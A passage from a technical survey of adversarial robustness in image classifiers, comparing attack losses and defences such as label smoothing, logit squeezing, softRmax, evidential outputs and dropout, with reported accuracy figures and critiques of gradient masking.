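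Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks built to resist l-infinity attacks. With their improved version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the logit difference and 48.5% with DLR. The differences were much larger for some individual networks. A defence by Pang and colleagues had 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0.0% under a targeted form of DLR. Across all 49 deterministic networks in their main evaluation, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points worse than the best attack in the set.

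This is why AutoAttack includes a DLR attack alongside the cross-entropy one. When Croce and Hein ran the full ensemble on those 49 networks, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and the difference exceeded 10 points in 13 cases. Logit size was only one cause of these differences. Others include badly chosen step sizes and training methods such as label smoothing, which *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) identifies as a source of gradient masking.

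Xuan and colleagues object that DLR is not untargeted, because it always aims at the wrong class with the largest logit. They are right, but this does not make their networks more robust, because robust accuracy does not depend on how the attacker chose the direction of a perturbation.

DLR requires a third-largest logit, and its targeted form requires a fourth, so neither works on the many safety classifiers that have only two classes, such as "benign" and "malignant" or "safe" and "unsafe". For a two-class image model, the plain logit difference is enough, because its gradient is ∇ₓg with the sign reversed and PGD's steps don't depend on the gradient's size. For text attacks that rely on probabilities, Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness test at least include recalibration, which requires fitting a single temperature on clean examples.

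## Label smoothing and replacements for the softmax layer

Training a network on different targets, or with another function in place of the softmax, can move the boundaries between classes, which rescaling a finished network does not do. Engineers have tried many such changes in place of adversarial training, which takes more computation. Most of the large gains they reported came from testing against weak attacks.

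### The finite gap that label smoothing aims for

In ordinary training the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The cross-entropy keeps falling as the logit gap widens, so the network never quite reaches its target and always has a reason to enlarge its logits. Label smoothing takes a share α of the target away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

target for class k = (1 − α) · yₖ + α / K

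Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The loss is lowest when the softmax outputs equal these targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, so the best gap between the correct class's logit and each of the others is ln(0.91 / 0.01), or about 4.5, and a wider gap raises the loss.

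| α | Target, correct class | Target, each other class | Best logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

Trained networks come close to these values. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing, from −0.55 to 4.5 at α = 0.1, and from −0.08 to 0.7 at α = 0.9. A network that meets the α = 0.9 target assigns only 19% confidence to its answers, regardless of its accuracy.

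Logit squeezing serves the same purpose more directly by adding to the loss a penalty, β‖z‖, that grows with the overall size of the logits in each training batch.

Shrinking the gap without also shrinking its sensitivity to the input makes an attack easier, so it isn't obvious why a smaller gap should help. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, took their idea from adversarial training, which increases robustness because it shrinks the sensitivity much more than the gap. They hoped that forcing the gap down would also reduce the sensitivity, without having to compute attacks during training.

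### What the early gains depended on

Label smoothing alone did not make networks robust in tests by Shafahi and colleagues. They attacked networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using 40 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Networks trained with only label smoothing had 0.00% accuracy at all three smoothing strengths tested, as did networks trained with only logit squeezing. The networks had become less sensitive to input changes, but the gap between their logits had also shrunk.

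The results changed when Shafahi and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the training images. Accuracy under PGD was about 12% with noise alone and 77% with noise and light label smoothing. They suggest that noise extends the low sensitivity from the training images to the slightly unnatural images that an attacker produces. Adversarial training still did better on MNIST, at 93%.

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing with noise seemed to make a network more robust than adversarial training did, and it takes less compute. The network trained with squeezing and noise kept 52.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy and 48.8% when the attack used the logit difference, compared with 45.8% and 46.9% for the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues. The squeezed network was also more accurate on clean images, with 92.7% against 87.3%.

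Shafahi and colleagues then tested a similar squeezed network against stronger attacks. Nine random restarts lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.9%, and 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.9%. They acknowledge that the adversarially trained network is more robust to attacks this strong, but they also write that extra steps do not substantially affect accuracy. The 11-point loss is substantial, given that the claimed advantage was about six points. It also shows that the 20-step attack had not converged, so even 40.9% may be too high. Madry's network keeps 44% accuracy even under AutoAttack, which was developed after these tests.

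Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, asked where the share α should go. They compared four choices:

- spread it evenly over the wrong classes
- give all of it to the class with the lowest logit
- divide it among the wrong classes, with more for those with lower logits
- give all of it to the strongest rival

They proved that every version amounts to ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on differences between logits. For instance, if all the probability α taken from the correct class goes to the class with the lowest logit, the penalty is α times the difference between those two classes' logits. Label smoothing is therefore related to logit squeezing.

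In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), networks trained with label smoothing always resisted attack better than undefended ones, but their accuracy was sometimes still very low. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.05, the best accuracy for a small CIFAR-10 network was 16%, compared with 10% for random guessing. According to a footnote, Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for too few iterations on two of the network and dataset pairs, and more "would have broken the models". The accuracy reported for those two pairs therefore reflects the limit on iterations.

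### How stronger attacks broke label smoothing

Fu and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network with heavy label smoothing (α = 0.9) and no added noise. They compared it with a network trained using Madry's adversarial training, varying the attack while keeping the perturbation budget at 8/255.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM, one step | 67.17% | 56.88% |
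| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 20 steps, logit difference | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| Targeted at each class in turn, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| AutoAttack's PGD on the cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from diversified starting points, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD images made on an undefended network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

Two rows of the table show gradient masking even without the newer attacks. One-step FGSM was more effective than twenty-step PGD, and adversarial images made on a different network were far more effective than a white-box attack on the label-smoothed network.

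Large logits cannot be the cause here, because smoothing had made them tiny. Switching the attack to the logit difference, which fixes attacks that fail on overconfident networks, changed almost nothing. The attack's starting point and step size mattered much more. The smoothed network kept 37.8% accuracy when Fu and colleagues started Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack from the original image, but only 8.5% when they started it from a black image. The gradient near the original image evidently leads the attack to a point where it gets stuck. Fu and colleagues say they have not found out why smoothing has this effect.

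They conclude that the robustness is incomplete, but a network with 0.15% accuracy has almost none. They also suggest that smoothing is worth trying where a modest defence is enough. The last row of the table is evidence against this, since an attacker who can train an ordinary network will fool the smoothed one more than nine times in ten without ever having seen it.

Engineers usually set α to about 0.1, but Fu and colleagues saw a marked effect against PGD only when α exceeded 0.3, so the usual value doesn't produce even the appearance of robustness. They didn't test smoothing combined with noise. In Shafahi's tests, that combination did better than Madry's network on transferred images, so it may have some real robustness, though no more than remained after the 1,000-step attack.

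Smoothing can also distort the evaluation of adversarial training. Naseer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples that started from large random perturbations. As they increased the smoothing, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0% to about 75%. The inflation largely disappeared when they replaced FGSM with a ten-step attack during training. They cite earlier work in which moderate smoothing improved adversarial training and heavy smoothing harmed it. The evidence therefore best supports adding a little smoothing to a multi-step method.

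### softRmax: a polynomial in place of the exponential

Label smoothing keeps the softmax and changes the training targets. Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, attribute overconfidence to the softmax's exponential. As an input moves far from the training data, the logits usually grow and the softmax assigns almost all the probability to one class.

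Their replacement starts from an identity. Write eᵢ for the point whose ith coordinate is 1 and whose others are 0. If each class has a bell curve of the same width centred on its own eᵢ, Bayes' rule gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Wang and Loog swap the bell curve, which falls off exponentially, for a function that falls off with the square of the distance:

pᵢ = ‖z − eᵢ‖⁻² / Σₖ ‖z − eₖ‖⁻²

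They call the result softRmax. Very far from all the points eᵢ, the distances become nearly equal and every class gets about the same probability. With two classes the difference is easy to see:

| Logits | Softmax confidence | softRmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 73% | 100% |
| 10 and 0 | above 99.99% | 55% |
| 100 and 0 | above 99.99% | 50.5% |

The point eᵢ nearest to the logits always belongs to the class with the largest logit, so softRmax and softmax choose the same label for the same logits. As with temperature, any real gain has to come from training. Wang and Loog argue that softRmax keeps the weights small because the logits have to lie near a point at distance 1 from the origin. Training can't lower the loss just by scaling up the weights, so it moves the boundary further from the training examples instead.

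On CIFAR-10, both versions of their network were about 80% accurate on clean images. Under BIM, a ten-step version of FGSM, with a budget of 0.1, the softmax network was 10% accurate and the softRmax network 44%. The attack was weak because each step covered only a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could change by the full amount only if every step moved it in the same direction. Against a stronger attack, 44% would be remarkable for a network without adversarial training, since the budget is about three times the usual one on pixel values from 0 to 1. When Wang and Loog raised the number of iterations, accuracy settled at a higher level for softRmax than for softmax.

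Wang and Loog give a second reason for the robustness. An attack that maximises the loss may push an image into the far region, where softRmax gives all classes similar probabilities. The loss rises there, but the label stays correct and the attack fails. They say this is not gradient obfuscation, because the loss surface is smooth. This explanation undermines their case, because even on a smooth surface the gradient can lead an attack away from adversarial images that lie in another direction.

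Their own experiment shows that such images exist. They built a crude attack that uses no gradients and moves each pixel of a digit by a fixed amount towards the average image of another digit. Against the softmax network, this was always weaker than the targeted gradient attack, as expected. Against softRmax, it was stronger for eight of the ten digits. For images of a 3, softRmax's accuracy was 51.7% under the gradient attack and 37.8% under the crude one. Softmax's accuracy under the crude attack was only 15.5%, so part of softRmax's advantage may be real, but moving towards an average image is a weak test. A better test would apply PGD to the logit difference, which doesn't reward a move into the far region.

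Ingendaa (2024) repeated the experiments and added two attacks in *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, a bachelor's thesis that Loog supervised. In these tests, softRmax helped against white-box attacks but not against black-box ones, a pattern that points to gradient masking.

Under attack, the softRmax network also had low confidence in its wrong answers, near chance level for the most extreme perturbations. This could help a system that refers doubtful cases to a person. But the confidence depends on where the attack moves the logits, so an attacker who steered them close to the point of a wrong class would get a wrong answer with nearly full confidence.

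### Bounded logits and fixed class centres

A simpler way to keep logits from growing too large is to cap them, for example by replacing each logit z with c · tanh(z / c), which lies between −c and c. With c = 5, no two logits can differ by more than 10, well below the gap at which the softmax's gradient vanishes in 32-bit arithmetic. But tanh is almost flat near its limits, so if the raw logits are far larger in magnitude than c, the useful gradient is lost at the cap instead. An attacker can avoid this by removing the cap and attacking differences between the raw logits, which give the same labels because tanh preserves order.

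The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss removes the exponential from training altogether. The designer fixes one centre μ for each class, with the centres spaced as far apart as possible. The network then learns to place the features z of each image near the centre of its class:

L = ½ ‖z − μ_y‖²

At prediction time the nearest centre supplies the label. An attack that simply maximises this loss can fall into the same trap as with softRmax, because it may drive the features away from the correct centre without bringing them nearer to a wrong one. An adaptive attack should maximise

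‖z − μ_y‖² − minᵢ≠ᵧ ‖z − μᵢ‖²

which is positive exactly when the label is wrong. It plays the same part as the logit difference does for an ordinary network. Robust accuracy measured only with the training loss says little about a classifier of this type.

### How evidence becomes a probability and an uncertainty

Evidential networks have a different purpose. They replace the softmax with an output that states both which class is likely and how much the network knows. For each class the network produces a non-negative number eᵢ, its evidence, usually by applying a function such as the exponential to the logit. From these it computes

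aᵢ = eᵢ + 1

S = Σ aᵢ

pᵢ = aᵢ / S

vacuity = K / S

The numbers aᵢ define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The distribution concentrates around one list when S is large, but spreads widely when S is small, and the vacuity then approaches one. Some Dirichlet models produce aᵢ directly, without adding one.

Three cases with ten classes:

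| Evidence | S | Highest probability | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for any class | 10 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 10 for every class | 110 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 90 for "cat", none for the rest | 100 | 91% | 0.10 |

The first two cases have identical class probabilities, so a softmax output is the same whether the network has no evidence about the image or plenty of conflicting evidence. If aᵢ is exp(zᵢ), the probabilities are those of the softmax and S is its denominator, which an ordinary classifier computes and then discards.

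An adversarial image is unlike anything in the training data, so one might hope that it would produce little evidence and high vacuity. The attack would then be detectable even when it changed the predicted label.

### Evidential outputs under attack

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested this hope on four Dirichlet models that differed mainly in their training losses. The paper used PGD to attack the labels and measured uncertainty by the spread of each Dirichlet distribution. None of the models kept its labels under attack. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an l2 distance of 0.5, the standard l2 budget. The scores are areas under a precision–recall curve, out of a best possible 100.

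| Model | Certainty picks out correct answers, clean | The same, attacked | Uncertainty picks out attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 98.7 | 7.8 | 42.1 |
| PriorNet | 92.9 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| DDNet | 97.6 | 18.1 | 57.3 |
| EvNet | 97.9 | 10.2 | 46.3 |

The fall between the first two columns overstates the damage to the uncertainty estimates, because this kind of score drops when correct answers become rare, even if the ranking stays equally good. The last column is easier to interpret because a random ordering of equal numbers of clean and attacked images scores about 50. Two of the four models did little better than that, and the other two did worse. At larger distances all four scored below 50, so attacked images tended to receive lower uncertainty than the originals, even though the attack did not target the uncertainty estimates.

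Kopetzki and colleagues then attacked the uncertainty estimates directly. The task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 images, the kind of image the networks were trained on, from photographs of house numbers. PostNet's score fell from 81.8 to 22.4 when the attacker made CIFAR-10 images look unfamiliar, and to 23.3 when the attacker made house numbers look familiar. Adversarial training made the labels more robust but did not help any model detect label attacks.

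The evidence function can also interfere with training. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, proved that a training example with zero evidence for every class contributes no gradient, so the network cannot learn from it. The problem is worst with ReLU, which turns every negative logit into zero. On CIFAR-100, their ReLU version reached 55.5% accuracy on clean images, while the exponential version reached 75.8%. To fix the problem, they add a term that raises the correct class's logit when it is negative, most strongly when the vacuity is high.

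The missing gradient also affects robustness testing, because the same factor multiplies the gradient with respect to the input. PGD on an evidential loss can therefore stall on an image for which the model outputs no evidence. Attacking the raw logits avoids this.

Evidential training normally includes a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Pandey and colleagues attacked CIFAR-100 networks with FGSM at increasing strength. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed low while accuracy fell, so it did not signal the errors. A stronger penalty made vacuity rise under attack but also lowered accuracy. At one high penalty setting, the standard evidential network classified only 34% of clean images correctly. Its expected calibration error was still 1.6%, because it spread its probabilities nearly evenly on many of those images. With the extra term, accuracy was about 70% and the calibration error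 was 26.4%, mostly from underconfidence.

The extra term also let the network learn from FGSM examples in adversarial training, which the standard version had trouble doing. Pandey and colleagues also tested with FGSM, so the result does not rule out catastrophic overfitting.

### Adversarial training with an evidential output

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) used a stronger test. Its method trains the network to give the correct class high evidence on clean images. A multi-step attack then searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the aᵢ, and a second term in the loss penalises that change.

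The logarithms are convenient because limiting their change also limits the change in both outputs. If a perturbation changes each log aᵢ by at most ρ, then S changes by at most a factor of exp(ρ), and each class probability by at most a factor of exp(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, these are changes of at most about 11% and 22%. The bounds hold only where the network keeps the change in each log aᵢ within ρ, which training encourages but does not guarantee.

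Sournac and colleagues compared their evidential networks with six other methods on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at 8/255, the same architecture and three training runs per method. Their networks had about the same robust accuracy as the best alternatives. Under one scheme for varying the training images, for example, robust accuracy was 56.5% for their method and 56.4% for the best alternative. Clean accuracy was 87.4% for their method and 85.4% for the alternative.

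The evidential network's clearer gain was in how well its uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. To measure this, a classifier answers inputs in order from most to least certain. The score is the number of wrong answers so far as a share of all inputs, averaged over the stages. Under attack in the same comparison, the evidential network scored 10.4% and its rival 11.2%. With so many errors, a perfect ordering would score about 9.5% and a random one almost 22%. The two networks made nearly the same number of errors, so the difference must come from the ordering.

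Most of the robustness comes from adversarial training, but the evidential loss also contributes. When Sournac and colleagues replaced only this loss with ordinary cross-entropy, average accuracy over clean and attacked images fell from 71.5% to 69.6%, and the ordering score worsened from 6.7% to 7.9%. They also removed the term that penalises change under attack, and average accuracy fell to 20.1%. For the average to be that low, the network must have been failing on clean images too, so the result does not show how an ordinary evidential network would perform.

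AutoAttack and PGD, the attacks used in these tests, are designed to change the label, not to make the wrong answer look certain. Kopetzki and colleagues showed how much more damage an attacker can do by targeting the uncertainty estimates, and the improved ordering has yet to be tested against that kind of attack.

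## Dropout during training

Dropout acts on earlier layers of a network than label smoothing and evidential outputs do. Ordinary dropout is active only during training, so it can protect a network only through the trained weights. Used alone, it leaves image classifiers with almost no robustness to adversarial perturbations at the standard l-infinity budget. Combined with adversarial training, it has raised robust accuracy by up to eight points in some experiments and slightly lowered it in others.

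### What spreading the weights protects against

Suppose an input holds ten identical copies of one feature, each with the value 1, and a linear classifier must give it a score of 1. The classifier can put a weight of 1 on one copy and 0 on the rest, or a weight of 0.1 on each of the ten. Both give every unaltered input the same score, but they respond differently when something alters the copies.

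| Damage to the input | Largest change in score, one weight of 1 | Largest change in score, ten weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy disappears | 1 | 0.1 |
| An attacker changes the copies by a total l2 length of ε | ε | 0.32 ε |
| An attacker changes every copy by up to ε (l-infinity) | ε | ε |

Spreading the weight across all ten copies reduces the worst harm from a missing copy by a factor of ten. It also lowers the l2 norm of the weights from 1 to √(10 × 0.1²), or about 0.32, and reduces the harm from an l2 attack by the same factor. The harm from an l-infinity attack stays the same, because the attacker can change all ten copies at once, and ten changes of ε, each multiplied by 0.1, add up to ε. This harm depends on the l1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 with or without spreading.

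Dropout leads to the spread version because that version's score varies less during training. At a dropout rate of one half, the single weight gives a score of either 0 or 2, while the ten weights give a score between 0.6 and 1.4 about nine times in ten. Both scores average 1, but the cross-entropy rises more when the score is below 1 than it falls when the score is above 1 by the same amount, so the steadier score has the lower average loss.

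For linear regression this effect has an exact form. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, show that dropping inputs at rate δ is the same as fitting the weights without dropout and adding a penalty:

sum of squared errors + δ / (1 − δ) · Σⱼ wⱼ² · Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of input j in training example i. At δ = 0.5, each example in the ten-copy case adds a penalty of 1 for the single weight and 0.1 for the spread weights. The penalty contains squared weights, as the l2 norm does, and has no term that limits the l1 norm.

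*On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same two norms also matter in two-class networks built from units such as ReLU, which behave linearly near any given input. For a given confidence, the smallest l2 perturbation that flips the label is inversely proportional to the l2 norm of the network's local weights, and the smallest l-infinity perturbation is inversely proportional to their l1 norm.

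Dropout can even make an l-infinity attack more effective. Suppose that one copy has the value 1 and the other nine are fainter, with the value 0.5. The dropout penalty depends on each input's contribution (weight times value), so for a total score of 1 it is lowest when all ten copies contribute 0.1. The clear copy then needs a weight of 0.1 and each faint copy a weight of 0.2. The l1 norm of these weights is 1.9, so the attacker can move the score nearly twice as far as if the classifier used the clear copy alone. The l2 norm is 0.61, compared with 1 for the clear copy alone, so dropout still reduces the effect of an l2 attack.

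Adversarial training pushes the weights the other way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked this out for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Its loss on an ordinary example is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the score in favour of the correct class. An l-infinity attacker with budget ε lowers m by exactly ε‖w‖₁ on every input, so adversarial training minimises

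log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

This loss is the same for both sets of weights if the ten copies are identical. If one copy is clear and the other nine are faint, the loss is lower when the classifier uses only the clear copy.

Experiments with small networks trained on handwritten digits are consistent with this. Goodfellow's team found that adversarial training made a network's weights much more localised. In *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, Nøkland (2015) found that adversarial training raised the share of hidden units with an output of exactly zero from 39% to 61%.

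### The adversary that dropout is optimal against

Blanchet and colleagues proved that dropout is the best possible defence against a certain adversary. Their main theorem covers generalised linear models, in which the prediction depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum. These models include linear, logistic and Poisson regression (for counts).

The theorem describes a game between a statistician, who chooses the weights, and an adversary, who corrupts the inputs. The adversary multiplies each input by a random factor under four restrictions:

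- the factor lies between 0 and 1 / (1 − δ)
- its average is 1
- the factors for different inputs are independent of one another
- they are also independent of the input values and the label

At δ = 0.5, the adversary can do anything from deleting an input to doubling it. The adversary tries to maximize the average loss, which the statistician tries to minimize.

Whatever weights the statistician picks, the adversary does the most damage with dropout noise, which sets each factor to 0 with probability δ and to 1 / (1 − δ) otherwise. The loss is a convex function of the weighted sum, so spreading the noise out raises the average loss. When δ = 1/2, for example, dropout noise takes only the values 0 and 2 and has a variance of 1, the most that the restrictions allow, while noise spread evenly between 0 and 2 has a variance of one third. The statistician's best response is therefore to train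 with dropout.

This guarantees that, if the new data differ from the training data only by noise of the permitted kind, the average loss on them is no higher than the training loss with dropout. The guarantee applies only to average loss, so the label of a particular input may still change.

An attacker who alters pixels looks at the image, computes the gradient and chooses the changes to work together, whereas the theorem's adversary fixes the probabilities in advance and draws each factor independently. The theorem's adversary multiplies each input by a factor, so it cannot alter an input of zero, such as a black background pixel. However, it can delete a bright pixel completely, which the standard l-infinity bound does not allow.

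Small coordinated changes can move the score more than much larger random ones. If every pixel in the earlier weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with weights of size w and mixed signs, has the value 0.5, dropout at a rate of one half changes each value by 0.5 either way. This typically moves the score by about 0.5 × 55 × w, or 28w. An attacker limited to 8/255 per pixel can change each value by only about one-sixteenth as much, but the attacker's coordinated changes move the score by 96w.

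Blanchet and colleagues extend the theorem to dropout on the hidden units of a network with one hidden layer, where the final score is again a weighted sum. The adversary in this version rescales the hidden units directly, using independent factors. An attacker who controls only the image can't choose the changes to those units freely, but can push many of them in a harmful direction together, which independent factors rule out.

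In practice, the theorem is more useful for judging how well a model will do on new data. Blanchet and colleagues give a formula for the dropout rate at which the training loss should exceed the true loss with a chosen probability. In simulated regressions with 10,000 examples and a target probability of 90%, the training loss exceeded the true loss 90% of the time, compared with 47% for ordinary least squares. The recommended rate is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so it falls to a tenth when there are 100 times as many examples.

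### Networks trained with dropout and then attacked

Goodfellow's team stated in 2014 that dropout, pretraining and model averaging do not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial inputs. Their main test case was a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. They used dropout to train networks of this type, and attacked this one on MNIST handwritten digits using FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.25.

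| Maxout network on MNIST | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.6% |
| Training with random noise of exactly ±ε on each pixel | 13.8% |
| Training with random noise between −ε and ε | 9.6% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 82.1% |

The network in the first row did about as well as random guessing, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. FGSM is a weak attack, so a stronger one could only have lowered the 10.6% accuracy.

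The two rows with random noise help explain why dropout does so little. Random changes mostly cancel out, and many of the noisy images are easier to classify than the originals, so training on them rarely includes the harmful combinations of changes that an attacker looks for. Dropout also selects its changes without regard to the gradient, so it rarely produces those combinations either.

These figures include no comparison with the same network trained without dropout. Yang and colleagues made that comparison using a large residual network, an image classifier in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), accuracy under ten-step PGD was 0.00% both with and without dropout. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it was 2.66% without dropout and 1.52% with it. With dropout, clean accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and rose by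 0.8 points on SVHN.

Later researchers agree. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) says that dropout is a good way to reduce overfitting but does not seem to provide any adversarial robustness, and notes that many of the networks in early attack papers used it. Guo and colleagues likewise contrast dropout and weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) with newer penalties on the network's gradients, which do improve robustness.

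### How far an attacker has to go

An accuracy of zero at a fixed perturbation budget could hide a small benefit from dropout. If dropout doubled the distance to the nearest adversarial image from 0.002 to 0.004, the classifier would still fail on every image at a budget of 0.031. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) measured the distance itself in the l2 norm and bounded it from above and below.

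An attack provides the upper bound, because any perturbation that flips the label proves that the nearest error is at least that close. The lower bound is a guarantee. No perturbation shorter than

minⱼ (z_c − zⱼ) / max ‖∇z_c − ∇zⱼ‖₂

can change the predicted class c. The minimum is over the rival classes j, and the maximum is over all inputs within some radius of the original. (The guarantee cannot extend beyond that radius.) The numerator is the logit gap, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which the gap can change nearby. Hein and Andriushchenko call this rate the local cross-Lipschitz constant.

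A good classifier should be nearly flat around each image and change steeply only between classes. A global constant, which covers the whole input space, reflects the steep parts and therefore gives a needlessly weak guarantee. For a network trained with dropout on CIFAR-10, the local constant gave a guarantee nearly eight times as large as the global one.

"Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation" compares dropout with weight decay and with a new method, cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises differences between the logits' gradients at the training images. Most of the networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 units. For one MNIST image of a 1, the attack needed an l2 perturbation of 1.1 to fool the dropout network, 1.2 for weight decay and 2.6 for cross-Lipschitz regularisation. The altered image still clearly showed a 1 in the first two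 cases, but in the third it looked like something between a 1 and an 8. The cross-Lipschitz networks were also more robust across MNIST, while the results on CIFAR-10 were mixed.

Dropout did best on the German Traffic Sign Benchmark, which has 43 classes of road sign. Its clean accuracy was clearly better than that of weight decay or cross-Lipschitz regularisation. The attack needed larger perturbations against dropout than against weight decay, and about the same size as against cross-Lipschitz regularisation. However, dropout's robustness guarantees were slightly lower than those of both other methods. These upper and lower bounds on robustness rank the methods differently, so the experiment doesn't settle which network was most robust. It does show that dropout isn't always the worst choice against an l2 attack, which spread-out weights ought to resist.

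The attack was fairly weak. It used the gradient at the original image to choose a direction, then searched along it for the point where the label changed. It worked on the logits, so large logits could not make the gradient vanish, but a multi-step attack would probably have found shorter perturbations. This weakness matters less for the small MNIST networks, because the guarantees were not far below the perturbation sizes the attack found.

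For deeper networks, there were no guarantees to check the attack's results against. On a 32-layer residual network, the attack needed perturbations two to three times larger with cross-Lipschitz regularisation than with dropout or weight decay. This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of cross-Lipschitz regularisation, because the method flattens the logits at the training images and the attack relied on the gradient at a single image.

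Dropout is an optional part of a residual network. Hein and Andriushchenko inserted it between the convolutional layers of each block, and Yang and colleagues compared versions with and without it. Knowing that a deployed image classifier is a residual network is therefore not enough to tell whether it was trained with dropout.

### Dropping pixels from traffic signs

Dropout can also remove parts of the input. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, trained residual networks on images of German traffic signs and on CIFAR-10 while setting a random share of the pixel values to zero. With 90% of the values missing in both training and testing, accuracy fell by only about 4% on traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 93.9% to 81.1%, or to 83.0% when the share of missing values varied at random during training.

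Hosseini and colleagues used a PGD attack that accounted for the randomness by following the average gradient over ten random masks drawn at each step. They tried cross-entropy and the logit difference as the loss, with and without a target class, and reported whichever worked best. They scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, so their CIFAR-10 budgets of 16/255 (l-infinity) and 1 (l2) are equivalent to the usual 8/255 and 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. The traffic-sign budgets were twice as large as those for CIFAR-10. A third type of attack could change 3% of the pixels by any amount.

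Accuracy under all three attacks improved as the drop rate rose, but clean accuracy fell somewhat. The gain was largest for the attack on 3% of the pixels, which fits the ten-copy example, because an attacker who replaces a few pixels does much the same harm as one who deletes them. At high drop rates, accuracy under this attack was about equal to clean accuracy when the classifier also averaged its output over ten masks and declined to answer if the probabilities were too evenly spread. The attack was not designed to get past the rule for declining, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

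These results provide little evidence about dropout during training, because the network also dropped pixels when it made its predictions. Hosseini and colleagues used a single trained network and varied only the drop rate at test time. The improvement from a low rate to a high one must therefore come from dropping pixels during prediction, which also makes the output random.

Ten masks per step are also few at such high dropout rates. If each mask removes 90% of the values, a given value has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being missing from all ten. About a third of the values therefore receive no gradient at each step, and most of the others receive one from only one or two masks. This makes the attack noisiest at the dropout rates where the defence appears strongest, so some of the gain may disappear with more masks per step. Hosseini and colleagues call their results preliminary.

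Dropping inputs doesn't always spread out the trained weights. In networks trained with 90% of the input values missing, the first-layer filters had large weights only at their centre. At that rate, a pixel's neighbours are usually missing, so a filter that depended on them would seldom work.

### Adding dropout to adversarial training

The first experiments combining dropout with training on FGSM examples aimed to improve accuracy on clean images. Goodfellow's team trained their maxout network with both, and its error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version reached 0.78%.

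This larger network scored 82.1% under FGSM in the table above. The figure probably overstates its robustness, since FGSM was also the attack used in training. Adversarial images made on the original network reduced the larger network's accuracy to 80.4%, slightly lower than under the white-box attack, which is a symptom of gradient masking.

Nøkland tested dropout combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the result depended on how he prepared the images. When he whitened them, which removes correlations between pixels, a convolutional network's error on unperturbed images was 14.5% with neither method, 13.0% with dropout, 13.6% with adversarial training and 12.6% with both. With simpler preparation, the network did best with neither method. He did not report how well the combined method resisted attack.

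Yang and colleagues did measure robustness. They had found that adversarially trained networks overfit badly. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with Madry's method classified 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images. Dropout is a standard remedy for overfitting, so they added it to three methods:

- adversarial training as Madry and colleagues defined it, which uses only the loss on attacked images
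- robust self-training (RST), which adds the loss on clean images to a multiple λ of the loss on attacked images
- TRADES, which adds to the loss on clean images a multiple β of the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and the attacked image

RST normally uses unlabelled images as well, but Yang and colleagues left them out to keep the comparison fair.

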